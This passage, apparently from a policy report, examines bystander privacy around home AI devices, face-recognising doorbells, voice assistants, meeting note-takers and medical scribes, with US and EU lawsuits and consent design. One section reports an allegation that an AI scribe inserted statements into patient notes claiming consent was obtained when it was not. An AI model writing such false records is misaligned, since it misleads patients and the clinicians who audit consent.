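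Software that ignores everyone who isn't enrolled requires nothing of a visitor, but it works badly for speech because, as one of the survey participants pointed out, the other half of a conversation can reveal what the ignored person said. It also has to analyse everyone's face or voice to recognise who isn't enrolled, as HomeView does. Blurring everyone avoids this recognition step. SITARA, a system described in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, blurs all faces by default and encrypts the originals, and a trusted service restores a face only with that person's consent. *MIRAGE* (2026) extends the idea by replacing a bystander's whole body with a synthetic figure. This helps on a busy street, but not much in a kitchen where the parents already know who is there.

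Visitors could instead signal that they want to be blurred. In *BLINDSPOT*, Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025) built a phone camera that blurs a person's face before storing or sending the video if the person signals with a hand swipe, a coded flash from a small LED or a message from a radio tag. The camera checks that the signal came from near that face, so that one person can't easily signal for another. The hand swipe takes effect in about 0.16 seconds but works only within three metres. The radio tag takes about two seconds but works in any light, and people in a preliminary study preferred it because it is discreet.

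The system doesn't need anyone's faceprint, which is an advantage. But it retains a face for only one second after last detecting it, so a guest who swipes and then leaves to fetch a glass would presumably have to swipe again on returning. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes broader problems with wearing markers to refuse recording. People have to expect the camera and prepare, the marker may reveal something about them, and every manufacturer has to cooperate.

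A visitor's phone could also list the devices in a house. One research app receives short radio broadcasts from each device, which include how long it keeps data and whether other companies get it. Other apps compare a visitor's preferences with the owner's settings and propose a compromise. These apps would inform people far better than a light can. However, a public list of a home's devices is useful to burglars, the connection leaves a trace of the visitor's phone, and a guest may still give in to the host.

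Deletion on request is the only method in the table that helps someone who learns of a recording afterwards. The household should accept a time, such as "Saturday, seven to eleven", and delete everything about the visitor from those hours, including descriptions and agent memories. Searching by photograph would be more convenient for the owner, but it would require face recognition on everybody else who came to the door. Either way, the visitor can't check that the files are gone.

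### When consent doesn't work

Consent to a home agent is meaningful only if the person knows what the agent senses and what the household will use it for. They must also be able to refuse without losing what they came for, and to change their mind later. If they refuse, the device must behave differently. In one study that Saqib and colleagues discuss, participants compared several aspects of consent and cared most that people gave it freely.

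Often there is no chance to ask. A courier is on camera before anybody in the house knows he is there, and Cobb and colleagues point out that he may pass many such cameras in a day without time to talk to the owners. A caller put on speakerphone in the kitchen may never learn that a smart display is on the counter.

Some bystanders can be asked for consent but can't freely say no. A nanny may fear for her job, and someone with a controlling partner may fear for their safety. Even the awkwardness of objecting is enough to keep many dinner guests quiet. So staying in the room after hearing about a microphone is weak evidence of consent.

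Young children can't understand what they would be agreeing to. A parent can decide for a four-year-old, but when the child visits a friend, her parent may have gone home before the display picks up her voice. Teenagers understand quite well and should have a say.

Some opt-out systems also require people to give up some of the privacy they want to protect. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou criticise Cardea, an earlier system that uses face recognition to apply preferences people have registered in advance. To keep her face out of strangers' videos, a person would have to put her faceprint in a central database. If a system hides everyone by default, only people who want to appear have to register, but this doesn't remove the problem completely. When somebody asks MIRAGE to restore a person in a recording, a trusted third party compares face templates from the recording with those of registered people.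 The templates from the recording could presumably include those of bystanders who never registered.

Agents make consent harder because what they can do with a recording keeps growing. According to a survey described in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, bystanders' wishes about awareness and consent differed between being recorded, being identified and having things inferred about them. An agent with access to old clips can go from recording people to inferring things about them when an owner asks a new question. A guest who agreed to a doorbell that announces visitors has not agreed to an analysis of how often she visits and with whom. A bystander's consent should therefore be for a stated purpose, as the household's permissions are.

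### Protection without asking, and the owner's case for recording

Protecting bystanders by default avoids most of these failures. If the camera shutter is closed whenever visitors are in the kitchen, they don't have to notice the camera, understand it or object to it, and nobody finds out which of them would have minded. Masking the pavement in the camera's image likewise protects people who will never know there was a camera.

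The burden of protecting bystanders falls on the owner, who is also the customer, and Pierce and colleagues observe that companies have little incentive to protect people who aren't buying anything. A stronger objection to limiting recording is that bystanders sometimes benefit from it. One focus-group member discovered after a bicycle theft that a neighbour's camera had been pointing at him. Another member doubted that this was legal, but the first was delighted because the camera had caught the thief. A guest with a violent former partner might feel safer with a camera at the door, and deleting recordings early can destroy evidence that a victim of abuse needs. So a bystander should be able to ask for more recording of herself as well as less.

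Owners have a strong security argument, since a burglar won't consent to being recorded and could use any opt-out available to guests. If every doorbell blurred the face of anyone who swiped a hand, thieves would learn the gesture. A camera that hides unfamiliar people hides the people it was installed to record, and the doorbell video in the Guthrie case was valuable because it showed a stranger. In the survey by Cobb and colleagues, 23 participants said they would make changes for other people only if the device stayed useful to them, for example for security.

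That argument supports recording the porch, and perhaps the inside of an empty house, but it hardly supports recording a dinner party while the hosts are at the table. Even on the porch, it justifies keeping a clip for a few days in case of a crime, which doesn't require a searchable description of every caller.

One compromise would be to show the owner blurred video and keep an encrypted original that opens only after a crime. One participant in Pierce and colleagues' study wanted something similar for a neighbour's property, preferring a blur to a complete block so that she could still see what was happening. Letting the people filmed consent to unblurring wouldn't be enough, since a burglar would have to approve. Somebody else would need to hold a key, and someone would need to check that person's decisions. Until such a camera is on sale, a short retention period is the simpler option.

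### A guest, a child, a courier and a neighbour

On Saturday, the parents have a friend to dinner. Before she arrives, they press the button that turns off the kitchen display's camera and microphone. If they want music later, they ask her whether they can turn them back on. Saying no to this is easier than saying yes to "Do you want us to turn it off?", because she only has to leave things as they are. If she says no, somebody plays the music from a phone.

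The doorbell will have recorded her arrival, so one of the parents tells her this at the door and says that the clips last three days. If she doesn't want them kept, the parents delete that evening's recordings of her and any descriptions, without asking why.

The four-year-old's friend is coming to play on Tuesday, when the parents are at work. They write to his mother the day before:

> We have a doorbell camera that keeps clips for three days, and a kitchen display that will be off while he's here. Our robot vacuum has a camera too, so we won't run it. If you'd rather the doorbell didn't record him either, we can pause it when you arrive and leave.

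The message lets the boy's mother refuse without cancelling the visit. It should come from the parents rather than the nanny, who didn't choose the devices and shouldn't have to defend them. The parents also have to cancel the vacuum's eleven o'clock run themselves, because a promise that depends on someone remembering at 10:55 is unreliable. If the boy dislikes the doorbell, they should pause it for him even though his mother has agreed to it.

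The courier gets a sign at the gate, which he can read before the doorbell camera films him, and a parcel box beside it, out of the camera's view. If he doesn't want to be filmed, he can leave the parcel in the box without having to talk to anyone. If he comes to the door anyway, the agent gets only the labels "adult" and "package". The household doesn't ask him to pose. A former delivery driver in one of the focus groups said that customers had told him to look left or right so that their cameras could capture his face, and that it made him feel "kind of creeped out".

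A privacy mask covers only the picture, so the doorbell's microphone may still pick up what the neighbour says on her own path. The parents should turn off sound in recorded clips and use the microphone only when someone answers a ring. If the doorbell can't record silent clips while keeping live sound for answering, they should leave its microphone off and talk through the door.

They should also show her the doorbell's view on a phone, since she can't tell from her side of the fence whether the camera is masked. She may want a larger mask than they chose, and they lose almost nothing by enlarging it slightly. They should offer to show her again whenever they move or replace the doorbell. When she comes in for coffee, they turn off the kitchen display as they would for any other guest.

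## Legal duties to people who never agreed

Showing the neighbour what the doorbell sees, or pausing it for a visiting child, is a courtesy, but the law may also require some of this, depending on where the house is, what the camera covers, and whether the software only records faces or also recognises them. Recognition raises the hardest legal questions because, as with HomeView, the software has to scan strangers too. In 2026 several people sued Amazon and Google over doorbell cameras that belonged to somebody else.

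### How a doorbell learns a face

Familiar Faces, which Ring launched in December 2025, is off by default. Once the owner turns it on, the camera detects any face that is close and clearly visible and adds that person to a library as a "New Face". According to Ring's *Familiar Faces*, the owner can name the person, and alerts change from "Person at Front Door" to "Chris at Front Door". The name also appears in written video descriptions, and the owner can filter the camera's history to find every clip of Chris. A library holds up to 50 people.

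Ring's 2K and 4K cameras recognise people at up to three or four metres, and its 1080p cameras at around two. A courier at the door is within range, but someone on the far pavement usually isn't. At launch, the facial recognition feature required a 2K or 4K camera, according to Ring's *Introducing Familiar Faces*. It now also works on 13 of the 1080p models, including two indoor cameras.

Ring deletes an unnamed face after 30 days without a match, but each new match presumably restarts the count, so a weekly courier's face could stay in the library for years. Ring deletes the whole library only when the cameras have recognised nobody for 180 days, which won't happen while they keep recognising the owners. If the parents in the invented household saved the nanny's face and she later left, her faceprint would stay until one of them deleted it. Even after a deletion, the camera adds the person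 again the next time they appear.

Ring's account of these periods has changed. In November 2025, Ring (2025) told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) that it removed unnamed faces after 30 to 180 days, depending on how long the customer kept video. Amazon (2025) told Senator Edward Markey that the period was 30 days, which is also the figure now on Ring's help page.

Google's version for Nest cameras works similarly. The camera saves snapshots of a face, and the app prompts the owner to say whether they know the person. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* suggests that an owner who doesn't know a person's name could enter a description such as "mail carrier", so Google evidently expects the library to include couriers.

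| | Ring | Nest |
|---|---|---|
| Where the face data is | Ring's cloud | The camera's own memory on newer models; the cloud on older ones |
| Who can open the library | The account owner | Every member of the home, with limits for children under 13 |
| Unnamed faces | Deleted after 30 days without a match | No period given |
| Where it is unavailable | Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon) and Quebec | Illinois, and all countries except the US, Canada, Japan and Australia |

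Covering one's face may no longer be enough to avoid recognition. Google's help page didn't mention clothing in March 2026, but by July the law firm Baird Holm's *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026) reported that Nest's familiar face detection also uses signals such as body size and clothing colour when a face is hidden. A courier who pulls up a scarf could still be matched, and a different courier in the same uniform could be matched by mistake. Using clothing colour also weakens the legal protection, because the Illinois law on biometric data covers scans of face geometry but doesn't list clothing colour.

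### Telling the owner to ask

Google and Ring both leave consent to the owner. Google tells owners to get a person's permission, if the law requires it, before saving their face data. But the camera has already captured and analysed the face by the time the app asks the owner to identify it. Ring warns that some laws require explicit consent from visitors before the owner turns the feature on. An owner can ask a nanny in advance, but can't know which couriers will come to the door.

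EFF pointed out that the feature needs a faceprint from everyone who comes into view, and argued that this is legally risky in states that require opt-in consent. When EFF asked whether Ring would seek consent from anyone besides the camera's owner, Ring referred to its earlier answer that the app reminds customers to comply with the law.

Deletion works the same way. According to Markey's office, as quoted in SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026), a person who wants their face data removed has to ask each device owner separately, which for a delivery driver could mean "hundreds or thousands of homes". Amazon has said its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If one door in fifty used the feature, a driver making 150 stops would be scanned at three new doors per shift and would not know which ones.

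The companies can withhold face recognition from a whole jurisdiction when they consider the risk too high. An older Google help page, *Familiar face detection*, says that Google disabled the feature in Illinois "as a precaution". Ring is even more cautious and doesn't offer the feature in Portland, although the city's ban hardly seems to cover a doorbell on a house. According to an expert quoted by Reader's Digest, the ban applies to private organisations in places open to the public, such as shops. A courier's protection therefore currently depends more on where the house is than on what its owner does.

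### The cases against Amazon and Google

Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Seattle on 1 June 2026. Hecht Partners' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that Ring collected his face data when he visited the homes of friends and family, without telling him or asking for his consent. He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose face the feature has processed. His claims rest on general laws, because Virginia has no equivalent of the Illinois statute:

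- Virginia's consumer protection act, on the ground that collecting the data secretly was unfair and deceptive.
- A Virginia law against using a person's name or picture for trade without written consent.
- Virginia's computer crimes act, which bars examining someone's identifying information without authority.
- Intrusion upon seclusion, a claim that courts developed for serious invasions of private life.

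The complaint also alleges that a faceprint is property that lost value when Ring took it. That loss may be hard to prove for someone who never planned to sell theirs. The complaint casts doubt on Ring's deletion periods because a customer can cancel a subscription and later resume recognition with the saved profiles. This argument looks weak because Ring says on its page that it deletes those profiles 180 days after the last match, so a customer can resume only within that time.

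The case is now called Ortega v. Amazon.com, and the plaintiffs have amended their complaint, according to Hagens Berman, a law firm representing them. In September Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case. *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026) reports two of Amazon's arguments: that the plaintiffs haven't shown their own faces were processed, and that they can't use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise.

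The first argument is serious because a person generally can't sue in federal court over something that happened only to other people. Walking past a Ring camera proves little, since many owners leave the feature off and its range is a few metres. Sigwalt's visits to friends make a better case, because a friend could look for him among the new faces in the library and take a screenshot as proof. A courier doesn't have a friend at every address who could do this. Amazon could perhaps search for him, but it would first need to make a faceprint of him and compare it with the libraries of millions of customers, which is the kind of search that critics of these cameras fear most.

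Amazon's second argument may be legally stronger. Virginia's legislators chose a milder approach than those in Illinois and Texas, who chose to regulate faceprints. Virginia's data protection act requires consent for sensitive data, including biometric data, but it leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general and rules out private lawsuits. Sigwalt is trying to use the consumer protection law to sue over a breach of that act, and a judge may well refuse to allow it.

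Google faces a similar case in California. Eight Virginia residents sued on 29 June 2026, Barbara Trevino of Glendale, California, sued on 1 July, and a third set of claims, Miller v. Google, followed on 17 July. *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila combined them on 4 September as In re Nest Privacy Litigation. The plaintiffs allege that Nest cameras scan everyone in view, including children, and that Google doesn't disclose how long it keeps unfamiliar faces. They rely on California and Virginia privacy laws. Trevino's claims include intrusion upon seclusion and violation of the right to privacy in California's constitution, which, unusually, applies to private companies as well as the government. Plaintiffs in one of the later suits say the intrusion "goes beyond scanning faces", according to Law360's *Google Sued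 Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data*.

The Virginia plaintiffs anticipate the objection about proof. In their complaint, quoted by SmarterArticles, they concede that they can't say for certain which devices scanned them, and blame this on how Google built the system. It would be odd if a company could defeat a claim about secret scanning by keeping the scanning secret. But a court can't just assume that each plaintiff was scanned, so the judges may have to decide how much evidence the plaintiffs need before the companies must open their records.

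All of these claims are allegations. By early November, no court had found either company liable or allowed the plaintiffs to represent a class. Google's response to the combined complaint was due on 1 December.

### Is the owner responsible, or the company?

The American lawsuits are against companies, but in Europe the device's owner can also be responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR exempts people who process data for a "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping a family photo album. The question is whether the exemption also covers a camera at the front door.

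The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in *Ryneš* (2014), under an earlier law with the same exemption. After attackers had broken his windows several times, František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his Czech home. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The recording helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the camera's legality. The court held that a camera covering even part of a public space points outwards from the private home, so using it isn't a *purely* household activity. Ryneš therefore had to follow data protection law, but the recording wasn't automatically illegal, because protecting his family and property could still count as a legitimate reason to film.

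In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), an English judge in Oxford County Court applied the same test to a Ring doorbell. Mary Fairhurst sued a neighbour, Jon Woodard, who had installed the doorbell and several other cameras. The judge accepted that the doorbell's video of passers-by was mostly incidental and that Woodard's interest in preventing crime outweighed the intrusion. She was much more critical of the sound recording. The devices could pick up conversations from far outside the picture, between people who didn't know they were being recorded, and she found that Woodard could have protected his home by less intrusive means. She also found that he had harassed Fairhurst, partly by misleading her about what the cameras did. A county court ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it supports the household's decision to turn off sound in recorded clips.

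In the invented household, the doorbell films a strip of pavement, which is enough to make the parents responsible under these rules. They would need a good reason to film, a sign, a short retention period and a way to answer requests for copies or deletion. They already have most of this. If they also masked the pavement, they would probably fall within the exemption again. The camera would still film the courier's face close up, because he stands on the porch, inside their boundary, but he may then have fewer rights against the parents than when it also filmed people walking past.

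The exemption protects only the household, so Ring or Google can't rely on it. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to a company that provides the means for household processing.

In the United States, storing faceprints on the device may shift legal responsibility from the manufacturer to the owner. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected claims over Apple's face and fingerprint unlocking because users created the templates themselves and kept them on their own phones, so Apple neither collected nor possessed them. Google might argue the same about newer Nest cameras, although the people in *Barnett* had enrolled their own faces, which no passer-by has done. If a court accepted the argument anyway, the owner might be the only one left to hold responsible, and the Illinois law covers individuals as well as companies. An owner who runs face recognition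 on a home server to keep the data away from Google could therefore take on legal risk that would otherwise fall on Google.

### When the law requires consent

Illinois has the strictest American rule. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company that wants to take someone's faceprint or voiceprint must first tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. Anyone whose rights it violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally. The state's supreme court has held that they don't need to show further harm. Since 2024 each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company. But if 10,000 couriers and neighbours each won $1,000, the company would still owe $10 million, which explains why both companies leave the feature off in Illinois.

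Texas also requires notice and consent before anyone captures a faceprint for a commercial purpose, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Only the attorney general can sue, so a courier in Houston can complain but must rely on the state to act, which it sometimes does. In 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over data it had collected without permission, according to Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois*. Google has kept some face-grouping features in its photo app out of Texas, but its help page lists Nest's face detection as unavailable only in Illinois and doesn't explain the difference.

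European law is closer to Illinois's. The GDPR treats a faceprint used to identify someone as specially protected data, and a legitimate interest in security isn't enough to justify processing it. The guidelines on video devices from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, describe a hotel that wants its cameras to recognise VIP guests, all of whom have agreed. The Board considers this unlawful unless every other guest has agreed too, because the cameras have to scan everyone to find the VIPs. Familiar Faces has the same problem on a porch facing the pavement, since it has to scan passers-by to recognise the family.

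Recording speech is subject to different rules. US federal law allows a recording if one party to the conversation agrees, but around a dozen states, including California, Washington, Florida and Maryland, generally require everyone's agreement when the conversation is private. Even under the federal rule, homeowners who are out can't consent to the recording of conversations in their home, though people often assume they can. If a nanny phones her doctor from the kitchen, for example, she or the doctor must agree to the recording, because the parents are not a party to the call.

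The law is less clear about the nanny's conversations with the child. Some American courts let a parent consent to recording on a young child's behalf if the parent reasonably believes the recording is in the child's best interests. A parent with real grounds to fear abuse might therefore be allowed to record the nanny talking to the four-year-old, though a microphone left on all day would also record the phone call. Employment law can add limits.

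### When a speaker records by accident

When a voice assistant mistakes another sound for its wake word, it can record guests' conversations without the owner intending it. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 31 March in a long-running case against Amazon, cites evidence of one to three misactivations per Alexa device per month, and hundreds of millions in total. An Alexa device checks for its wake word about 2.4 million times a month and wakes wrongly about once in every million checks. Even at that low error rate, roughly one in every hundred recordings is a mistake.

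The nanny's 27 hours are about a quarter of the household's waking week. If the kitchen display made two such mistakes a month, spread evenly over waking hours, it would record her by accident about six times a year.

The ruling separated people who had registered a device from people who only lived with one. Judge Robert Lasnik dismissed the registered users' consumer protection claims, largely because Amazon had disclosed that misactivations happen. He assumed that Amazon had misled some people about how it kept or deleted recordings, but the plaintiffs hadn't shown that this harmed them or that they had read the relevant statements.

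Three people who had never registered an Alexa device can continue with wiretap claims against Amazon over accidental recordings, under federal law and the laws of Washington, Florida and Maryland. Amazon argued that its terms bind everyone who uses Alexa on a customer's account. The judge disagreed, because using an appliance someone else bought doesn't mean accepting the buyer's contract. A fourth person lost his claim because he had bought the device with his wife and authorised her to set it up for them both. A nanny who had no part in buying or setting up the display would be in a much better position.

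The judge did, however, treat a deliberate request, such as asking Alexa for a song, as consent to being recorded, because the device can't work without recording the request. More surprisingly, he applied similar reasoning to some accidental recordings. Lorlie Tesoriero, the plaintiff from Washington, knew by the time the case began in 2021 that the device could wake by mistake, but she went on living with it and using it. The judge treated that as consent under Washington law, so her state claim covers only recordings made before the case began. Her federal claim has no cut-off date.

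This gives people who want to treat bystanders well a reason not to inform them. If the parents explain misactivations to the nanny and she keeps coming to work, Amazon may gain a defence if she sues. A court could also treat a dinner guest's staying as agreement, though it is weak evidence. The parents should still tell the nanny, because otherwise they would be keeping her ignorant for the sake of a lawsuit she will probably never bring. But telling her helps her much more if she can also turn the microphone off.

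The ruling also leaves bystanders to sue one at a time, and few people will hire a lawyer over a short clip of everyday conversation. In July 2025 the judge had let registered users proceed as a class but not unregistered users, because the unregistered users' claims raised too many individual questions, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. The registered users asked him in April 2026 to restore their claims, and Amazon opposed the request in May.

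Apple and Google settled their versions of this dispute, and neither admitted wrongdoing:

| Case | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | $95 million; up to $20 for each of up to five devices | Approved; payments began in early 2026 |
| Google Assistant | $68 million | Agreed in January 2026, subject to a judge's approval |
| Alexa, accidental recordings | None | Three individual wiretap claims continue |
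| Alexa, voiceprints in Illinois | None | Class certified; mediation set for 29 October 2026 |

The Siri settlement paid people who had owned or bought an Apple device, so a visitor recorded by a friend's speaker got nothing unless she had one herself. The Illinois case has a similar gap. According to *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025), it covers residents for whom Amazon created a voiceprint with its Voice ID feature, which mostly means people who enrolled. The Illinois case had not settled as of early October.

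### The household's doorbell and kitchen microphone

The table shows how these rules would apply to the invented household in each of six places. It is a rough guide, not legal advice, and is especially rough for Europe, where national laws on recording speech vary.

| Place | Doorbell | Kitchen microphone | What a bystander still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Filming the pavement makes the parents responsible; recognition needs explicit consent from everyone scanned | The company is responsible; the parents may be exempt; secret recording is a crime in some countries | A way to learn which homes have filmed her |
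| UK | Much the same, with sound judged more strictly than video in *Fairhurst* | The company is responsible; the parents may be exempt | A clear claim against the parents if the camera covers only their porch |
| Illinois | Video is allowed; recognition needs written consent, and both companies leave it off | Secretly recording a private conversation needs everyone's consent | Protection from ordinary video and written descriptions |
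| Texas | Commercial faceprints need consent; Ring leaves recognition off, Nest apparently doesn't | One party must agree | The right to sue over a faceprint |
| Washington | Video is allowed; both companies offer recognition | Everyone must agree, but knowing about the risk and staying can count | An easy way to refuse without leaving |
| Virginia | Video is allowed; both companies offer recognition, and the lawsuits will test general privacy laws | One party must agree | Proof that a camera scanned her |

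None of the laws in the table stops the parents from keeping a plain video of a courier for three days, which seems right because he came to their door and a thief might too. It is more troubling when an owner complies with every rule and the bystander still has no practical recourse. Suppose a house in Virginia has Familiar Faces on, and the owner labels a driver "slow Tuesday guy" and filters the clips to see how long he takes over each delivery. The driver gets no notice, since Ring advises owners to notify the people they save but doesn't check that they do. If he finds out anyway, he can ask for deletion, but the owner can refuse. If the owner agrees, the camera adds him again the following Tuesday. Even if Virginia gave him a right to sue, he would have to know which of the 150 households had labeled him.

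Illinois's biometric law has a similar gap for written descriptions. A camera that reports "woman in a green cardigan, arrived 8:40" has made no faceprint, so the law probably doesn't apply, even when the parents can tell who she is.

A change in the product would help the driver more than better enforcement. A camera needs only the parents' faceprints to recognise them. It has to scan the driver too, but it could discard his template as soon as it finds no match, as Apple's exclaves are meant to do with images. Ring and Google keep unmatched faces mainly so that the owner can name them later instead of enrolling people deliberately. Discarding unmatched templates might not satisfy the law in Illinois or Europe, where the scan itself can require consent, but there would be none left to label, search or leak.

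The household's retention table allows faceprints of the parents only. Neither Ring nor Nest has a setting that limits faceprints this way, so the parents should leave face recognition off at the front door and look at the camera image when someone rings.

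## Agents in workplaces, and in homes where people work

A dinner guest who dislikes the kitchen display can ask her friends to turn it off, which will probably cause only a moment of awkwardness. The nanny would have to ask her employers, who could use the recordings when they decide whether to keep her on. Employees in meetings and patients in consultations are in a similar position because they depend on whoever chose the device and controls what it stores, and the recordings can affect their pay, promotion or treatment.

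### Meeting assistants

Otter.ai's Notetaker joins a video call as an extra participant, sends the audio to Otter's servers as people speak, and produces a transcript. If a user connects it to a calendar, it looks for meeting links and joins the calls by itself. *An Uninvited Guest* (Vosburg, 2026) examines a case at Carleton College, where a teacher received a transcript of a call that nobody remembered asking Otter to record.

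In Vosburg's tests, Notetaker always appeared in the participant list, and the host had to let it in. But he could also record calls through Otter's browser extension or its website, and then the other participants got no notice. He concluded that in cases like the teacher's, somebody had probably turned on automatic joining and forgotten. A person who tried Otter a year ago and never opened it again could still be sending it to meetings. An expiry date on the calendar permission would prevent this.

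Justin Brewer, a Californian without an Otter account, sued the company on 15 August 2025 over a Zoom meeting he attended that February. *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025) alleges that Otter's Notetaker asks only the host for permission, and only when the host isn't an Otter customer. If the host has connected an Otter account, Notetaker may join without asking anyone. Otter can email participants a warning beforehand, but that setting is off by default. Participants other than the host can't turn Notetaker off. Read.ai, a rival, lets anyone in the meeting stop the recording.

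The suit also concerns what happens to the recordings. Otter trains its AI on audio it calls "de-identified" and on transcripts that may contain personal information, and its privacy policy tells customers to get any necessary permission from their co-workers. It keeps personal information for as long as its purposes require. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) explains that one of those purposes is training, which has no natural end date, and that a reader has to connect two separate passages to find this out. The plaintiffs, whose cases the court has combined, also allege that Otter makes voiceprints to identify the same speaker across meetings. An employer with such a system could collect everything one employee had said in a year of recorded meetings.

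Otter argued that it can't be an eavesdropper because it merely provides a service for its customer. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretap and biometric claims continue but dismissed the computer hacking claims, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that her reasoning on eavesdropping depended on the allegation that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes. The ruling only allows the case to go on, but it gives employers a good reason to choose a supplier that doesn't train on their meetings.

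Notetaker is usually visible, but Granola, another note-taking product, captures sound from the user's own computer, so nothing joins the call. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), the plaintiffs in a July 2026 suit quote Granola's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola says it doesn't save the audio, and it offers a chat message and a video watermark to tell people about the transcription, but both are off by default. The federal wiretap claim may fail because the Granola user's own consent is enough under federal law. In states that follow the same rule, a manager could probably legally transcribe a conversation with an employee about their performance without telling them.

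Employers can choose better settings than these. Fireflies, a competitor, turns its notices on by default, although users can turn them off, according to *How Consent & Notifications Work on the Fireflies Desktop App*. In May 2026 Google introduced a Google Meet setting that requires participants on supported devices to agree before recording, transcription or automatic note-taking begins. It is off until an administrator turns it on, according to Google's *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts* (2026). When it is on, an employee using a supported device will know about the recording, but she may not feel free to refuse while her manager waits.

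Microsoft Teams can name the people speaking in a meeting room if they have enrolled their voices. Employers allow enrolment by default, but each employee has to opt in. Teams can then build the voice profile from what the employee says in meetings. Microsoft's *Overview and configuration of voice and face enrollment* says a profile is deleted as soon as its owner unenrols, after a year without use, or within 90 days of the employer deleting the account. Someone who hasn't enrolled appears as "Speaker 1", and other people can't attach a name to that label, according to Microsoft. Anyone at the room's console can also turn off recognition for the whole meeting. These protections are sensible, but if three of the four people in a meeting have enrolled, everyone there can tell that Speaker 1 is the fourth.

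### Listening tools in the consulting room

Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Jose Saucedo found out that one had recorded him when he read the notes from a July 2025 appointment at Sharp HealthCare in San Diego. According to the notes, he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it, but he says neither was true. He also alleges that the scribe, a product called Abridge, inserted such statements automatically (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). According to the suit, the clinic apologised and told him the recording could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month.

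Sharp declined to comment on the case. The suit estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, and it cites a state law that allows $5,000 per violation, according to ArcaMax. Awards of $5,000 for each of 100,000 patients would total $500 million.

If the allegation about the notes is true, it is more serious than a doctor forgetting to ask, because a clinic checking whether its doctors obtain consent would look in the notes, where the software would have filled in the answer. The scribe should be unable to start until the patient has recorded their own consent, for example by signing a form or confirming on a tablet.

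Patients filed a similar suit against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in April 2026, also over Abridge, according to TechTarget. eMarketer's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* notes that Abridge's own website gives doctors a script for asking patients. Time is therefore a more plausible main obstacle than the lack of a script. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family doctors around Toronto in late 2024. Fifteen described the demands of introducing the scribe and getting consent. Ten described unwanted material in the notes, such as casual remarks about a patient's relatives, who had not consented and may not have been in the room.

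Patients are also more likely to agree to an AI scribe after a brief explanation than after a detailed one. For *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system. After a brief description of the scribe, 81.6% consented, but only 55.3% did after a longer one that covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved. All the patients had encountered a scribe before, and more than four in five had a college degree, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. Still, the drop suggests that many patients who consent after a brief description have not agreed to what actually happens.

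Some patients would stay and say less. In the same survey, 35% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illegal activity. Self-censorship could do the most damage in therapy, where even a complete transcript is of little use if the patient has left out the reason for coming. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that therapy providers increasingly use these tools.

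Clinicians benefit from AI scribes, but how much is uncertain. In a randomised trial of 238 doctors, two scribes each reduced the workload that doctors reported, according to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review published in August 2026. Doctors using one of the scribes spent about 9.5% less time on notes but had to correct clinically significant errors, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*. The August review rates confidence in the evidence as limited for burnout and low for time saved. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% among 263 clinicians in 30 days, but the study had no comparison group.

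*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* measured an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day among frequent users and no significant change in burnout. Most of the doctors surveyed, however, believed they were saving hours a week. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 13.6 minutes is about 40 seconds per patient. One patient's refusal therefore takes very little of the doctor's time, so a clinic has no good reason to make refusing difficult.

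Some hospital patients can't consent to an AI scribe recording them, as a junior doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* pointed out. Dementia and delirium, for example, can leave a patient unable to consent. The safest default is to leave the scribe off for these patients unless the person who can legally decide for them agrees. A scribe on a shared ward would also need a way to avoid recording the patient in the next bed.

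### Nannies, cleaners and carers

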